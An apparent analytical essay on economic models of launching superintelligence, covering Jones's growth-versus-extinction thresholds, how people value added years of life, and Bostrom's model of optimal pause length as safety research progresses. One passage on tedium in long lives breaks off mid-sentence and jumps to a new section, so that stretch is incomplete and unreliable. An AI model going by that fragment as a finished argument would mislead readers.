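
A successful launch might make people rich as well as long-lived. Suppose superintelligence did nothing about aging but let the 33-year-old woman buy anything she wanted for her remaining 40 years. If she already lives comfortably, she should be willing to accept far less risk for this wealth than for a much longer life.

Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk a planner who wants the greatest total well-being should accept in return for faster economic growth, longer lives, or both. The final version appeared in a journal in 2024.

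### How quickly money loses value

Jones begins with a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year, so a 1 percent chance of losing that year is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. The 10 percent gain is larger, so society should switch the AI on. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the equivalent loss would be 12 percent and society should never start.

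As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss from running it then equals the gain. How soon they reach that point depends on γ (gamma), the rate at which extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

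If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption would grow 55-fold and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 percent richer and the total risk of extinction would have reached 4 percent.

The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. Jones uses a standard formula for the value of a year of life at consumption c:

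u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

He sets the value of being dead at zero and chooses the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth six times average consumption. If we count the average American's consumption as 1 and set γ at 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

A year of life at today's average consumption is worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Unlimited wealth therefore makes a year of life only a sixth better. If γ is 3, the improvement is at most a twelfth.

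### The risk thresholds

In Jones's second model, society launches the AI once or never, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of launch. The planner adds up the value of everyone's years under each option. Launching is better if the risk is below

1 − (value without AI)/(value with AI)

This has the same form as Bostrom's threshold but also includes consumption and discounting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. The planner also discounts the future at a net rate of 1 percent a year, so discounting and mortality together reduce the weight of future years by 2 percent annually.

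With γ at 2, the value of life without AI is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

Life would be worth 350 if every year reached the ceiling of 7, but it falls short by 25 because people are not infinitely rich. Growth of 10 percent cuts the shortfall to about 8 and raises the total to 342, so the threshold is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. Unlimited consumption from the first day would remove the shortfall altogether but raise the threshold only to 7.1 percent, because ordinary growth would bring people most of the way to the ceiling anyway.

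If AI also halves mortality, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. The combined rate of discounting and mortality falls from 2 percent to 1.5, and the value with AI becomes

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 467 − 9 = 458

The threshold jumps to 29 percent. Jones's results for three values of γ are:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
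|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Nearly all of the 29 percent comes from longer life. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the threshold at γ = 2 would still be about 26 percent.

The top row shows why the choice of γ matters so much. If γ is 1 or lower, unlimited consumption has unlimited value, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers values above 1. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a blog post that reworks his equations, puts measured values at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives thresholds of about 10 percent for faster growth alone and 34 percent if mortality is also halved. Longer life still makes a much bigger difference than wealth, but wealth matters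 more than it does when γ is 2 or 3.

### Why added years escape the ceiling

Jones explains the jump by noting that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units," since both are chances of dying. A person facing an annual mortality hazard m and an annual extinction risk δ has a chance of surviving T years of e^(−(δ + m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two. Someone with a 1 percent annual chance of dying of disease therefore has the same chance of survival as someone with half a percent from disease and half a percent from AI. A cure can directly offset a risk of extinction, whereas money can offset it only through the utility it adds, which has a ceiling.

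A hundredfold rise in this year's income would go on things the woman wants less and less. An extra year of life starts again with food, a home and the company of friends. Jones (2025), in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, remarked that we don't need a fourth flat-screen television but more years in which to enjoy the high living standards we already have. (He assumes that, apart from discounting, an added year is worth as much to someone who has already lived 150 years as to someone who has lived 50.)

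Without discounting, as in Bostrom's basic model, the threshold for a doubled life expectancy is 50 percent. Discounting at 1 percent a year reduces this to 25 percent, because the combined rate of mortality and discounting falls only from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. This is why Jones's thresholds for halved mortality approach 25 percent as γ rises and wealth matters less.

The argument is weaker for poor people. Someone who consumes $10,000 a year, a quarter of Jones's American average, can gain much more from extra consumption before reaching the ceiling on utility. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption would justify a risk of about 29 percent for this person, and halving mortality alone would justify almost exactly the same risk. The formula also implies, absurdly, that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, so it is a poor guide to the interests of a large part of humanity.

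Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products may also raise the ceiling. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics, and people today can't buy what a superintelligence would invent. If such inventions made each year twice as good, as in some of Bostrom's cases, without lengthening life, the threshold would be about 46 percent instead of 7 percent. Jones has shown that more of the things we already buy would not justify much risk, but it is less clear that the same is true of everything a superintelligence could provide.

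Jones also acknowledges a limit of his model, which treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Notes on a lecture he gave at Princeton describe the resulting choice as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption" (Markus' Academy, 2023). Many people feel that extinction is worse than the equivalent number of separate deaths, and Jones accepts that this could lower the thresholds. The equivalence is more natural for a purely selfish person, whose own chance of dying is 10 percent either way, unless dying along with everyone else is itself worse for them.

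### Caring more about the future

Jones finds that caring more about the distant future makes a planner more cautious when AI brings only wealth, but less cautious when AI also halves mortality. With γ at 2, lowering the net discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent cuts the threshold for unlimited consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the threshold from 30 to 91 percent.

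The net discount rate can be negative because it is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. Adding the mortality rate gives a combined rate of 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The total value of the future is roughly the value of one year divided by this combined rate, so a rate one eleventh as large makes the future about eleven times as valuable. The threshold for acceptable extinction risk is then close to 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent.

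Individual life expectancy in this example only doubles, from 100 years to 200, rather than rising elevenfold. Most of the rest of the increase comes from population growth. Jones keeps births per person constant, so halving mortality permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point, and the planner counts all the additional people.

Jones anticipated this objection and gave a second example to show that population growth "is not important." In this example, the same number of people are born each year whatever happens, everyone lives for a fixed time, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at once, and the planner would accept up to a 50 percent risk to achieve that.

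This only partly answers the objection. It shows that a planner can accept a very large risk for longer lives without permanently faster population growth. But the acceptable risk is 50 percent in the second example, down from 91, and much of the drop comes from leaving out that faster growth. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* confirms that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how the planner values additional people. If AI raises annual population growth from 1 percent to 2, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when each additional person counts equally, 36 percent when the planner values the logarithm of population, and 8 percent when the value of additional people declines even faster.

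A self-interested person can ignore births and use their own discount rate. If γ is 2, growth is 10 percent and mortality halves, someone who discounts their future at 1 percent a year should accept a risk of up to 29 percent, and someone who doesn't discount it at all should accept up to 52 percent. Jones is therefore right that patience can make a person more willing to gamble on a longer life, but the 91 percent figure is irrelevant to what is good for that person.

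Jones's later work avoids the problem. Houlden describes a version of the model with separate discount rates for a person's own later years and for the welfare of later generations. If people discount their own lives at 1 percent and AI doubles their life expectancy, the threshold is about 25 percent. In his 2025 slides, Jones gives the same figure and adds that it holds even if the discount rate for later generations is zero.

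### Pausing, and growth without AI

Jones leaves out the possibility that a delay could make AI safer, and his first model assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden changed both assumptions. With γ close to 1, AI growth of 10 percent and an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, society should run the AI for 37 years if there is no other source of growth. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, the best running time falls to 15 years, which cuts the total risk of extinction from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

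Houlden then supposed that AI would bring growth of 30 percent a year and that a six-month pause would reduce the annual extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of the cases he tried, the pause did slightly more harm than good because it delayed the growth. It helped only when extra consumption lost value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case, it made the future about 3 percent more valuable.

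Houlden also let society choose how long to pause, assuming safety progress of 10 or 20 percent a year. At 10 percent, waiting five years cuts the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.6, and waiting 13 years cuts it to 0.27. His original results favored pausing only when extra consumption lost value slowly. But in August 2025 he reported that his code had sometimes returned a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. Corrected code showed that some pause was best in further cases, so the original table makes pausing look less attractive than it is.

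None of these calculations determines how long to wait for a longer life. In Houlden's extension, people lose some years of fast growth during a pause. If AI could stop aging, the losses would also include the lives of those who died during the pause, which is much more serious by the same-units argument.

### What Jones has published since

In the 2025 paper that accompanies his slides, Jones assumes that someone will develop powerful AI and asks how much we should spend to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

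Jones's main case assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone over the next decade, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, even people who care nothing for future generations should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations. In a third it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These numbers depend heavily on guesses about how well safety spending works, for which there is little evidence.

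Jones has since become more doubtful that the benefits will come quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that "weak links", the tasks AI can't yet do, will hold back growth until AI can do nearly all of them. In a talk in May 2026, he gave the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. An infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer, because people would still need everything else. Harm could come much sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

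This affects the earlier thresholds because Jones's 2023 model assumes the benefits start as soon as society has survived the launch. If faster growth and lower mortality both arrive 20 years later, the threshold with γ at 2 falls from 29 percent to about 21 percent. A 20-year delay made little difference when the gain was 1,400 undiscounted years, but it matters more when the gain is a doubled lifespan and people discount their future.

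## Whether additional years of life lose value

Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. If the 33-year-old woman refuses it, one explanation is that a second 40 years would be worth less to her than the first. In that case, 1,400 more years would probably be worth less than 35 times as much to her as 40 more years, so the 97 percent threshold is too high.

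Economists call a valuation concave when each additional year adds less value than the one before. Let u(L) be the value of living L more years, and set the value of dying now at zero. Launching is better when

(1 − x) × u(1,400) > u(40)

so the risk threshold is 1 − u(40)/u(1,400). Everything depends on how much more 1,400 years are worth than 40.

### Curves with and without a ceiling

Health economists often use a power function, which raises the number of years to an exponent below 1. A typical exponent is 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40 years, so with this exponent it is worth 35^0.74, or about 13.9, times as much. The threshold is 1 − 1/13.9, or about 93 percent.

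This curve explains why she refuses the coin flip. Doubling her remaining years to 80 multiplies their value by 2^0.74, or 1.67, so a half chance of that is worth only 0.84 times what she already has. Heads would have to give her about 102 years before she should accept. But the same curve barely lowers the risk she should accept for 1,400 years.

A bounded function behaves very differently. Take

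u(L) = 1 − exp(−L/40)

which rises toward 1 and never passes it. Forty years are worth 0.63, 80 years are worth 0.86, and 1,400 years are worth almost exactly 1. The threshold is 1 − 0.63, or 37 percent. A woman with these values would refuse the coin flip however long a life heads brought, because half of 1 is less than 0.63.

Refusing to flip for 80 years is therefore consistent with a threshold of either 93 percent or 37 percent. Asking people about a coin flip between immediate death and 1,400 healthy years would be more informative. The woman with the power function should accept that flip, since it is worth nearly seven times what she has, and the woman with the bounded function should refuse it.

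Later years lose value much faster under the bounded function than under the power function. Under the power function, the 1,400th year still adds about 40 percent as much as the 40th. Under the bounded function, the 200th year adds about 2 percent as much as the 40th, and the 1,400th adds less than a trillionth as much. The number 40 in the bounded function's formula determines how quickly the value falls, and replacing it with 200 raises the threshold to 82 percent.

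| How she values years | Value of 1,400 years relative to 40 | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 35 times | 97% |
| Power function, exponent 0.85 | 20 times | 95% |
| Power function, exponent 0.74 | 14 times | 93% |
| Power function, exponent 0.65 | 10 times | 90% |
| Bounded function, scale of 200 years | 5.5 times | 82% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 1.8 times | 44% |
| Bounded function, scale of 40 years | 1.6 times | 37% |

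### Discounting also sets a ceiling

With a constant mortality hazard m and a discount rate ρ, the discounted value of the rest of a person's life is 1/(m + ρ). At 3 percent, the two options are worth

1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 years without a launch

1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6 years after a successful one

and the threshold is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 percent. Even a person who could never die would have only 1/0.03, or 33.3, discounted years, which would raise the threshold to just 45 percent. Discounting caps the value of a long life much as Jones's γ caps the value of wealth.

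The resemblance to the bounded function is exact. Hammitt and Tunçel (2015), in *Preferences for Life-Expectancy Gains*, point out that discounting future years of life is mathematically equivalent to being averse to risk about how long one lives, because the only way to lengthen a life is to add years later on. The bounded function with a scale of 40 years is the same thing as discounting at 2.5 percent a year. It gives a lower threshold than discounting at 3 percent only because the 37 percent figure treats the woman's 40 years as certain. If 40 years is instead an average over people who die at different times, as in Bostrom's model, the same function gives 49 percent. (Under his constant hazards, the power function gives 93 percent either way.)

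Discounting lowers the threshold far more than the power function does, so it needs a good justification. At a rate of 3 percent a year, the weight given to a future year halves with every 23 years of delay. At 33, the woman would value a good year at 56 half as much as a good year now, and she would give up four good years in her eighties for one extra year today. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that a mere difference in date gives a person no reason to care less about part of their own life, and it is hard to see how the woman could answer that argument.

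In Hammitt and Tunçel's survey, the median discount rate for consumption was 5 percent a year. But people may discount later consumption partly because they expect to be richer by then, which isn't a reason to put less value on being alive.

### How researchers measured the curve

The exponents come largely from medicine, where doctors need to know whether patients would risk dying in surgery for a chance of living longer. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed only 14 patients, all with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy but could kill the patient straight away. The patients were "quite averse" to that risk, and for several, radiotherapy appeared to be the better choice. According to Hammitt and Tunçel, 12 were risk-averse over the whole range from zero to 25 years, while the other two would gamble over the first few years but not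 over longer periods.

The figure of 0.74 matches the average in *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients* (Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues, 1994) for Dutch men who had recovered from testicular cancer. The men were 31 on average. Interviewers first asked each man to choose between five certain years in perfect health and a coin flip between ten years and immediate death. They then varied the number of certain years until he had no preference. Someone who valued all ten years equally would have settled on five, but the average answer was 3.7.

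Each man then considered two more coin flips, one between death and the number of years he had just named and the other between that number and ten, which gave further points on his curve. Of the 26 men who answered, 22 were risk-averse. The men's exponents ranged from 0.30 to 1.78, which would put their thresholds for 1,400 years between 66 and 99.8 percent. The interviewer may also have affected the results. One interviewer's patients averaged 0.65 and the other's 0.87, although a difference that large could have arisen by chance in such small groups.

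These answers may not measure the value of later years at all. Stiggelbout and colleagues distinguish a time effect, in which people value distant years less, from a gambling effect, in which they dislike risking their lives. They suspected that the gambling effect was usually stronger. One man was willing to give up years of life to avoid illness, but he refused any gamble that could kill him, "even if it is only one percent". He could value his fortieth year as highly as his first and still refuse every launch of superintelligence. It is debatable whether such an absolute refusal is rational, since he presumably accepts a small risk of death whenever he crosses a road.

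*Towards a better QALY model* (Abellán-Perpiñán, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by not using gambles. The related working paper, *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, describes two surveys of the Spanish public. In the first, 977 people said how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given illness. In the second, 300 people compared ten-year futures that differed only in the first year. The researchers then looked for the curve that best predicted the second group's answers from the first group's.

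The predictions were acceptable for only 7 of 41 illnesses if all years counted equally, but for 32 with an exponent of 0.65, which makes each additional year count for less. Nobody had to gamble, so fear of gambling can't explain this pattern, but impatience can. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their method whether people value a year less because it comes later or because many others come before it.

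They also report that average exponents in earlier studies ran from 0.74 to 1.03. An exponent above 1 means that later years gain value. Experiments by Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto would be expected to produce some of the higher figures, because they allowed for the way people misjudge probabilities and so attributed less of people's caution to how they value additional years. Their later paper, *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* (2005), which Bostrom cites, again found concave curves across several states of health. Bostrom uses exponents of 0.65, 0.74 and 0.85.

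Survey results from the general public are more mixed. *Evidence on Individual Preferences for Longevity Risk* (Delprat, Leroux and Michaud, 2013) found that about three quarters of an American panel were not risk-neutral about how long they would live. People with higher incomes were more likely to be risk-averse, but age and education made no detectable difference.

Hammitt and Tunçel asked 1,246 French residents to choose between different ways of gaining about a month of life expectancy. One option lowered their risk of death only over the next ten years. Another lowered it by the same fraction in every future year, which mostly helps in old age, when the risk is highest. Risk-averse people should prefer the first option and risk-seeking people the second. About 14 percent consistently answered as risk-averse people would, 16 percent consistently answered as risk-seeking people would,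 and 23 percent were indifferent throughout. The rest fitted none of these patterns. Hammitt and Tunçel also describe an earlier British study of 129 people, in which 22 percent were risk-averse and 23 percent risk-seeking.

The cancer patients were overwhelmingly cautious, while the French public was about evenly split. Illness might explain the difference, but the questions were also very different. The patients had to imagine dying immediately, whereas the French respondents compared small changes in risks they already faced. Launching superintelligence is more like the patients' gamble in this respect. But if the patients were cautious mainly because they dreaded immediate death, we can learn little from their answers about how much they would value a year in the distant future.

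### From ten years to fourteen centuries

All these measurements cover a few decades at most, and the exponents of 0.74 and 0.65 come from questions about ten years. Applying them to 1,400 years is extrapolation, and the result depends almost entirely on the shape assumed for the curve.

The Dutch patients' average answer of 3.7 certain years fits two curves that give very different thresholds. A power curve with an exponent of 0.69 gives a threshold of about 91 percent, while a bounded curve of the kind used above, with a scale of 9 years, gives about 1 percent. The patients' average answers to the other two coin flips are slightly closer to the bounded curve, but we can't determine from these averages whether the woman should accept a 91 percent risk of death or almost none.

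The bounded curve with a scale of 9 years is hard to believe, because it implies that a person of 33 should barely care whether she has 20 more years or 40. In the much larger Spanish survey, the power curve also predicted people's choices far better than a bounded one. But a curve that predicts choices well over ten years can still fail over centuries, where it has not been tested. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, a framework for valuing safety and health in British policy, leaves nonlinear valuations of length of life to future research.

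### Bostrom's robustness check

Bostrom finds that diminishing value makes the best launch date somewhat later but "does not radically alter the overall picture." The order of his calculation limits what this result can show. He discounts the future at 3 percent a year, then doubles the quality of life after a successful launch, and only then applies the power function that represents diminishing value.

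By that stage the value of a successful launch has shrunk to about 65 discounted QALYs, compared with 18 without a launch. The power function therefore applies to a ratio of 3.6 rather than 35. In a simple choice between launching now and never, an exponent of 0.74 lowers the threshold from 72 to 61 percent. That is a real change, but it reflects how someone who discounts at 3 percent values a few dozen extra QALYs, and it doesn't show whether a ninth century of life would be worth much to someone who doesn't discount.

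Bostrom also tries a bounded function, but the bound has little effect on his result. He chooses the function to bend about as much as the power function at 65 QALYs, which puts its ceiling at about 250. The prize reaches less than a quarter of that ceiling, where the curve is still nearly straight, and the threshold is about 69 percent. If we apply the same function to undiscounted years of equal quality, the 1,400-year life reaches the ceiling, and the threshold falls from 97 to 85 percent. Bostrom notes that bounded functions can lead to much more caution than power functions when the discount rate is low and life after the launch is much better.

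The problem with his calculation is that discounting removes most of the long life before the curve is applied. This does not mean the calculation is biased toward launching. If anything, it may count impatience twice, because the Spanish exponent was estimated from undiscounted years and already includes any preference for earlier ones.

### Whether a very long life would become tedious

We can't tell from the measurements how much a year of life several centuries from now should be worth, so we need a reason to think it would be worth less. The best-known one comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

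Williams thought that categorical desires, such as a wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, keep us going because they give us a reason to stay alive. A wish for a comfortable bed usually isn't categorical, because it only matters if we are going to be alive anyway. He argued that if Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to a person like her, and mean something to her, will eventually have happened. But if her character changes enough to give her new desires, it is unclear why the person she is now should want that later life for herself.

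John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures are repeatable. A person may climb a mountain once and have no wish to do it again, but can keep enjoying good meals, music, sex and prayer with enough time between them. Much of Elina's misery also came from having to hide her age and outlive everyone she loved. After a successful launch, by contrast, the woman's friends could live as long as she does.

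I would add that the world changes too, →

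## When to launch if waiting makes AI safer

So far the woman of 33 has had two choices, a launch today or no launch ever. Developers could also launch later, after more work on safety. Each year of waiting makes the launch less likely to kill her, but she might die before it happens.

Bostrom assumes that catastrophe risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, the rate of safety progress. At a rate of 5 percent a year, a risk of 50 percent falls to 47.5 percent after one year and to 30 percent after ten. He works out the best launch date for rates between zero and 99 percent a year but doesn't estimate the true rate, so readers have to decide which is realistic.

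### The rule for waiting

Let p be the catastrophe risk today and r the rate at which it falls. As before, m0 and m1 are the annual chances of dying before a launch and after a successful one, and 1/m1 is 1,400 years.

If developers put off the launch by a year, the woman gets that year of ordinary life. The risk also falls by r × p, which is worth r × p × 1,400 years to her. But with probability m0 she dies during the year and loses the (1 − p) × 1,400 years she could have expected from a launch today. Waiting pays when

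1 + r × p × 1,400 > m0 × (1 − p) × 1,400

Dividing by 1,400 turns the 1 into m1, and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The right-hand side is the risk threshold when the alternative to launching is waiting a little longer. If safety never improves, r is zero and the threshold is 97 percent, as in the go/no-go model. If risk falls by 5 percent a year, the threshold is

(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.0513) = 0.32

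(The formula uses 0.0513 because the risk falls continuously through the year.) The option of waiting therefore cuts the threshold from 97 percent to 32 percent. A longer life expectancy then makes almost no difference, since even a million years would raise the threshold only to 33 percent.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by 5 percent of its current level. The best time to launch is then almost nine years from the start, when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. The table compares this date with some others.

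| Launch date | Catastrophe risk | Share of people still alive | Expected years from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| In 4 years | 41% | 90% | 755 |
| In 9 years | 32% | 80% | 774 |
| In 20 years | 18% | 61% | 713 |
| In 30 years | 11% | 47% | 611 |

Waiting nine years adds 74 expected years, but any launch between 4 and 15 years from now comes within 3 percent of the best result.

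This means selfish people could make others much safer by giving up little themselves. A reader of Bostrom's forum version worked out an example with a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year. The best selfish choice is to launch after eight months, which gives 1,120 expected years of life. People willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent rather than 19 percent.

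### Why fast and slow progress both favor an early launch

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is never much more than nine and a half years, whatever the rate of progress. If risk falls by 1 percent a year, developers should launch at once, because a year of waiting removes only half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of people die. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait drops to 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent, because faster progress removes nearly all of the risk sooner, leaving little reason to wait longer.

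Much longer waits require a much higher starting risk. At 95 percent, with progress of 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14 years for this case, but the same forum reader reprogrammed the model and found that this was a mistake.)

Most published estimates of AI risk are well below 50 percent. If the risk today is 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, it is already under the 32 percent threshold, so the rule favors launching immediately. This result, probably the timing model's most striking, depends on the assumed death rate.

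### How many people die while we wait

Bostrom sets m0 at 2.5 percent a year because the average person has 40 years left. At that rate, about 560,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people would die each day. His introduction gives the true figure as 170,000 a day, or about 0.75 percent a year. The model therefore exaggerates the immediate loss of life from waiting by a factor of more than three.

Both figures can be right because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. A constant hazard brings many of those deaths forward into the next few years. This greatly affects the decision whether to wait five or ten years, but hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the total number of years of life.

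With m0 at 0.75 percent and progress of 5 percent a year, the threshold is

(0.0075 − 0.0007)/(0.0075 + 0.0513) = 0.12

Starting from 50 percent, the risk would take nearly 29 years to fall that far. But this estimate errs in the other direction because it assumes a permanent death rate of 0.75 percent, which would give the average person another 133 years to live. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

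A better calculation starts their death rate at 0.75 percent and raises it by just under 4 percent a year, which keeps their average remaining life at 40 years. It applies the same rule at every date, using the death rate at that date. The threshold then rises as people age while the catastrophe risk falls, and the two meet after about 17 years, at a risk of 21 percent. The wait is almost twice as long as in Bostrom's version, but 17 percent of people die during it instead of 20 percent.

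The correction also changes the answer for lower risks. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 5 percent a year, the best choice is a wait of about six years instead of an immediate launch. So even on purely selfish grounds, and even for an average person with a chance at 1,400 years, the case for launching at a 20 percent risk is weaker than Bostrom's tables suggest. (All of these corrected figures are averages over the whole population, and a person's own best date depends heavily on age.)

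### Whether the launch would ever come

One critic in the LessWrong discussion suspected that the model would postpone the launch forever. If the best delay under the model is three years now, a year later it should be three years again, because the people alive then will still have 40 years left on average.

The best wait depends on the catastrophe risk as well as life expectancy, and the risk falls during the wait. In the worked case, the best wait is 8.8 years when the risk is 50 percent. After a year, the risk is 47.5 percent, the threshold for launching is still 32 percent, and the best wait is 7.8 years. With constant rates, each year of waiting shortens the remaining wait by exactly one year.

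Bostrom's own version of the worry is harder to dismiss. The people with the power to launch may always be healthy and not very old, so waiting for decades would suit them. By the end of those decades, a new cohort would have replaced them and would have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about cases where one dominant company or an international body controls the launch date.

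New cohorts would delay the launch. If births kept the population's death rate at 0.75 percent, then in year 17, when people alive today would want to launch at a risk of 21 percent, the population as a whole would accept a risk of only 12 percent and would prefer to wait until about year 29. Leaders who always had a 0.2 percent annual chance of dying, typical of people around 40 in rich countries, would wait about 59 years, a finite delay but a disastrous one for most people alive today.

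An endless delay would need some other cause, such as procrastination. Bostrom compares the procrastinator to a swimmer who has decided to go in but can't face the cold water. At every moment, waiting another minute seems better than getting wet.

### Impatience, better lives and safer lives

The basic rule treats all years as equally valuable. Bostrom goes on to add discounting, a better quality of life after success, and the power function. Putting the worked case through his formulas gives these dates:

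| How people value the years | Best wait |
|---|---|
| All years equal | 9 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 15 years |
| The same discounting, with life after success twice as good | 6 years |
| The same again, with a power function (exponent 0.74) | 9 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of a successful launch from 1,400 years to about 33. The ordinary years people live while waiting then become a sizable part of what they have to lose. The effect is greatest when safety progress is slow. At a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, people who don't discount should launch immediately, while people who discount at 3 percent should wait 29 years.

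If life after a launch would be much better, impatience instead favors launching sooner, since every year of delay postpones the better life. When life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait. But in the worked case with 3 percent discounting, even unlimited improvements in quality would raise the threshold no higher than 52 percent, because it would still be worth waiting to improve the odds of reaching that life.

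The power function makes people more cautious again, which lengthens the wait from six years to nine. The match with the first row of the table is a coincidence. Someone who accepts only one or two of the adjustments can get quite a different date.

Progress in ordinary medicine has a simpler effect, because it lowers people's risk of dying while they wait. The threshold depends on m0 − m1, the gap between today's death rate and the rate after a launch, so there is little reason to hurry if medicine nearly closes that gap. Bostrom imagines learning that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now, and developers could use the time to make AI very safe. The treatment wouldn't need to exist yet, as long as people could confidently foresee it.

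He thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the time superintelligence arrives, they are more likely to rise than fall. AI systems just short of superintelligence could help people make new bioweapons or deploy huge numbers of autonomous drones, or they could push rival powers into war. Any of these would make waiting more dangerous. But it would be odd to treat them only as reasons to launch sooner, since a government could respond by restricting those systems.

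### Studying the finished system

The rate of safety progress is unlikely to stay constant. Until developers build a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. After that, they can study the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until the system is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch.

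He expects the gains in Phase 2 to come early, because researchers will solve the easier problems first. In one of his scenarios the system is ready today, and the rate of safety progress drops in four steps. The table starts from a risk of 50 percent and applies the basic rule at each step.

| Stage of the pause | Annual fall in risk | Risk at the end | Threshold during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
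| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% | 2% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% | 8% |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% | 32% |
| After that | 2% | Keeps falling slowly | 54% |

During the first 1.3 years, the risk is far above the threshold, so developers should keep waiting. Then progress slows, the threshold rises from 8 to 32 percent, and the risk of 26 percent is low enough to launch. Bostrom's full model, with discounting and the other adjustments, gives the same pause of 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 percent, and a little over six years if it is 80 percent.

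These pauses match the lengths of his stages because they end at the points where he assumes progress slows. He offers reasons to expect rapid early gains, but no evidence that they would end after 16 months. If progress of 25 percent a year lasted for five years instead of one, the best pause under the basic rule would be more than five years. In the model, pausing is worthwhile for as long as safety work is going quickly, and nobody knows how long that would be.

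Falling death rates would lengthen the best pause here too. If ordinary medicine brought mortality down to the post-launch level as soon as the system was ready, the best pause from a starting risk of 50 percent would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, it would be about 15 years. Doubling the death rate instead would still leave the best pause at 1.3 years.

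### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

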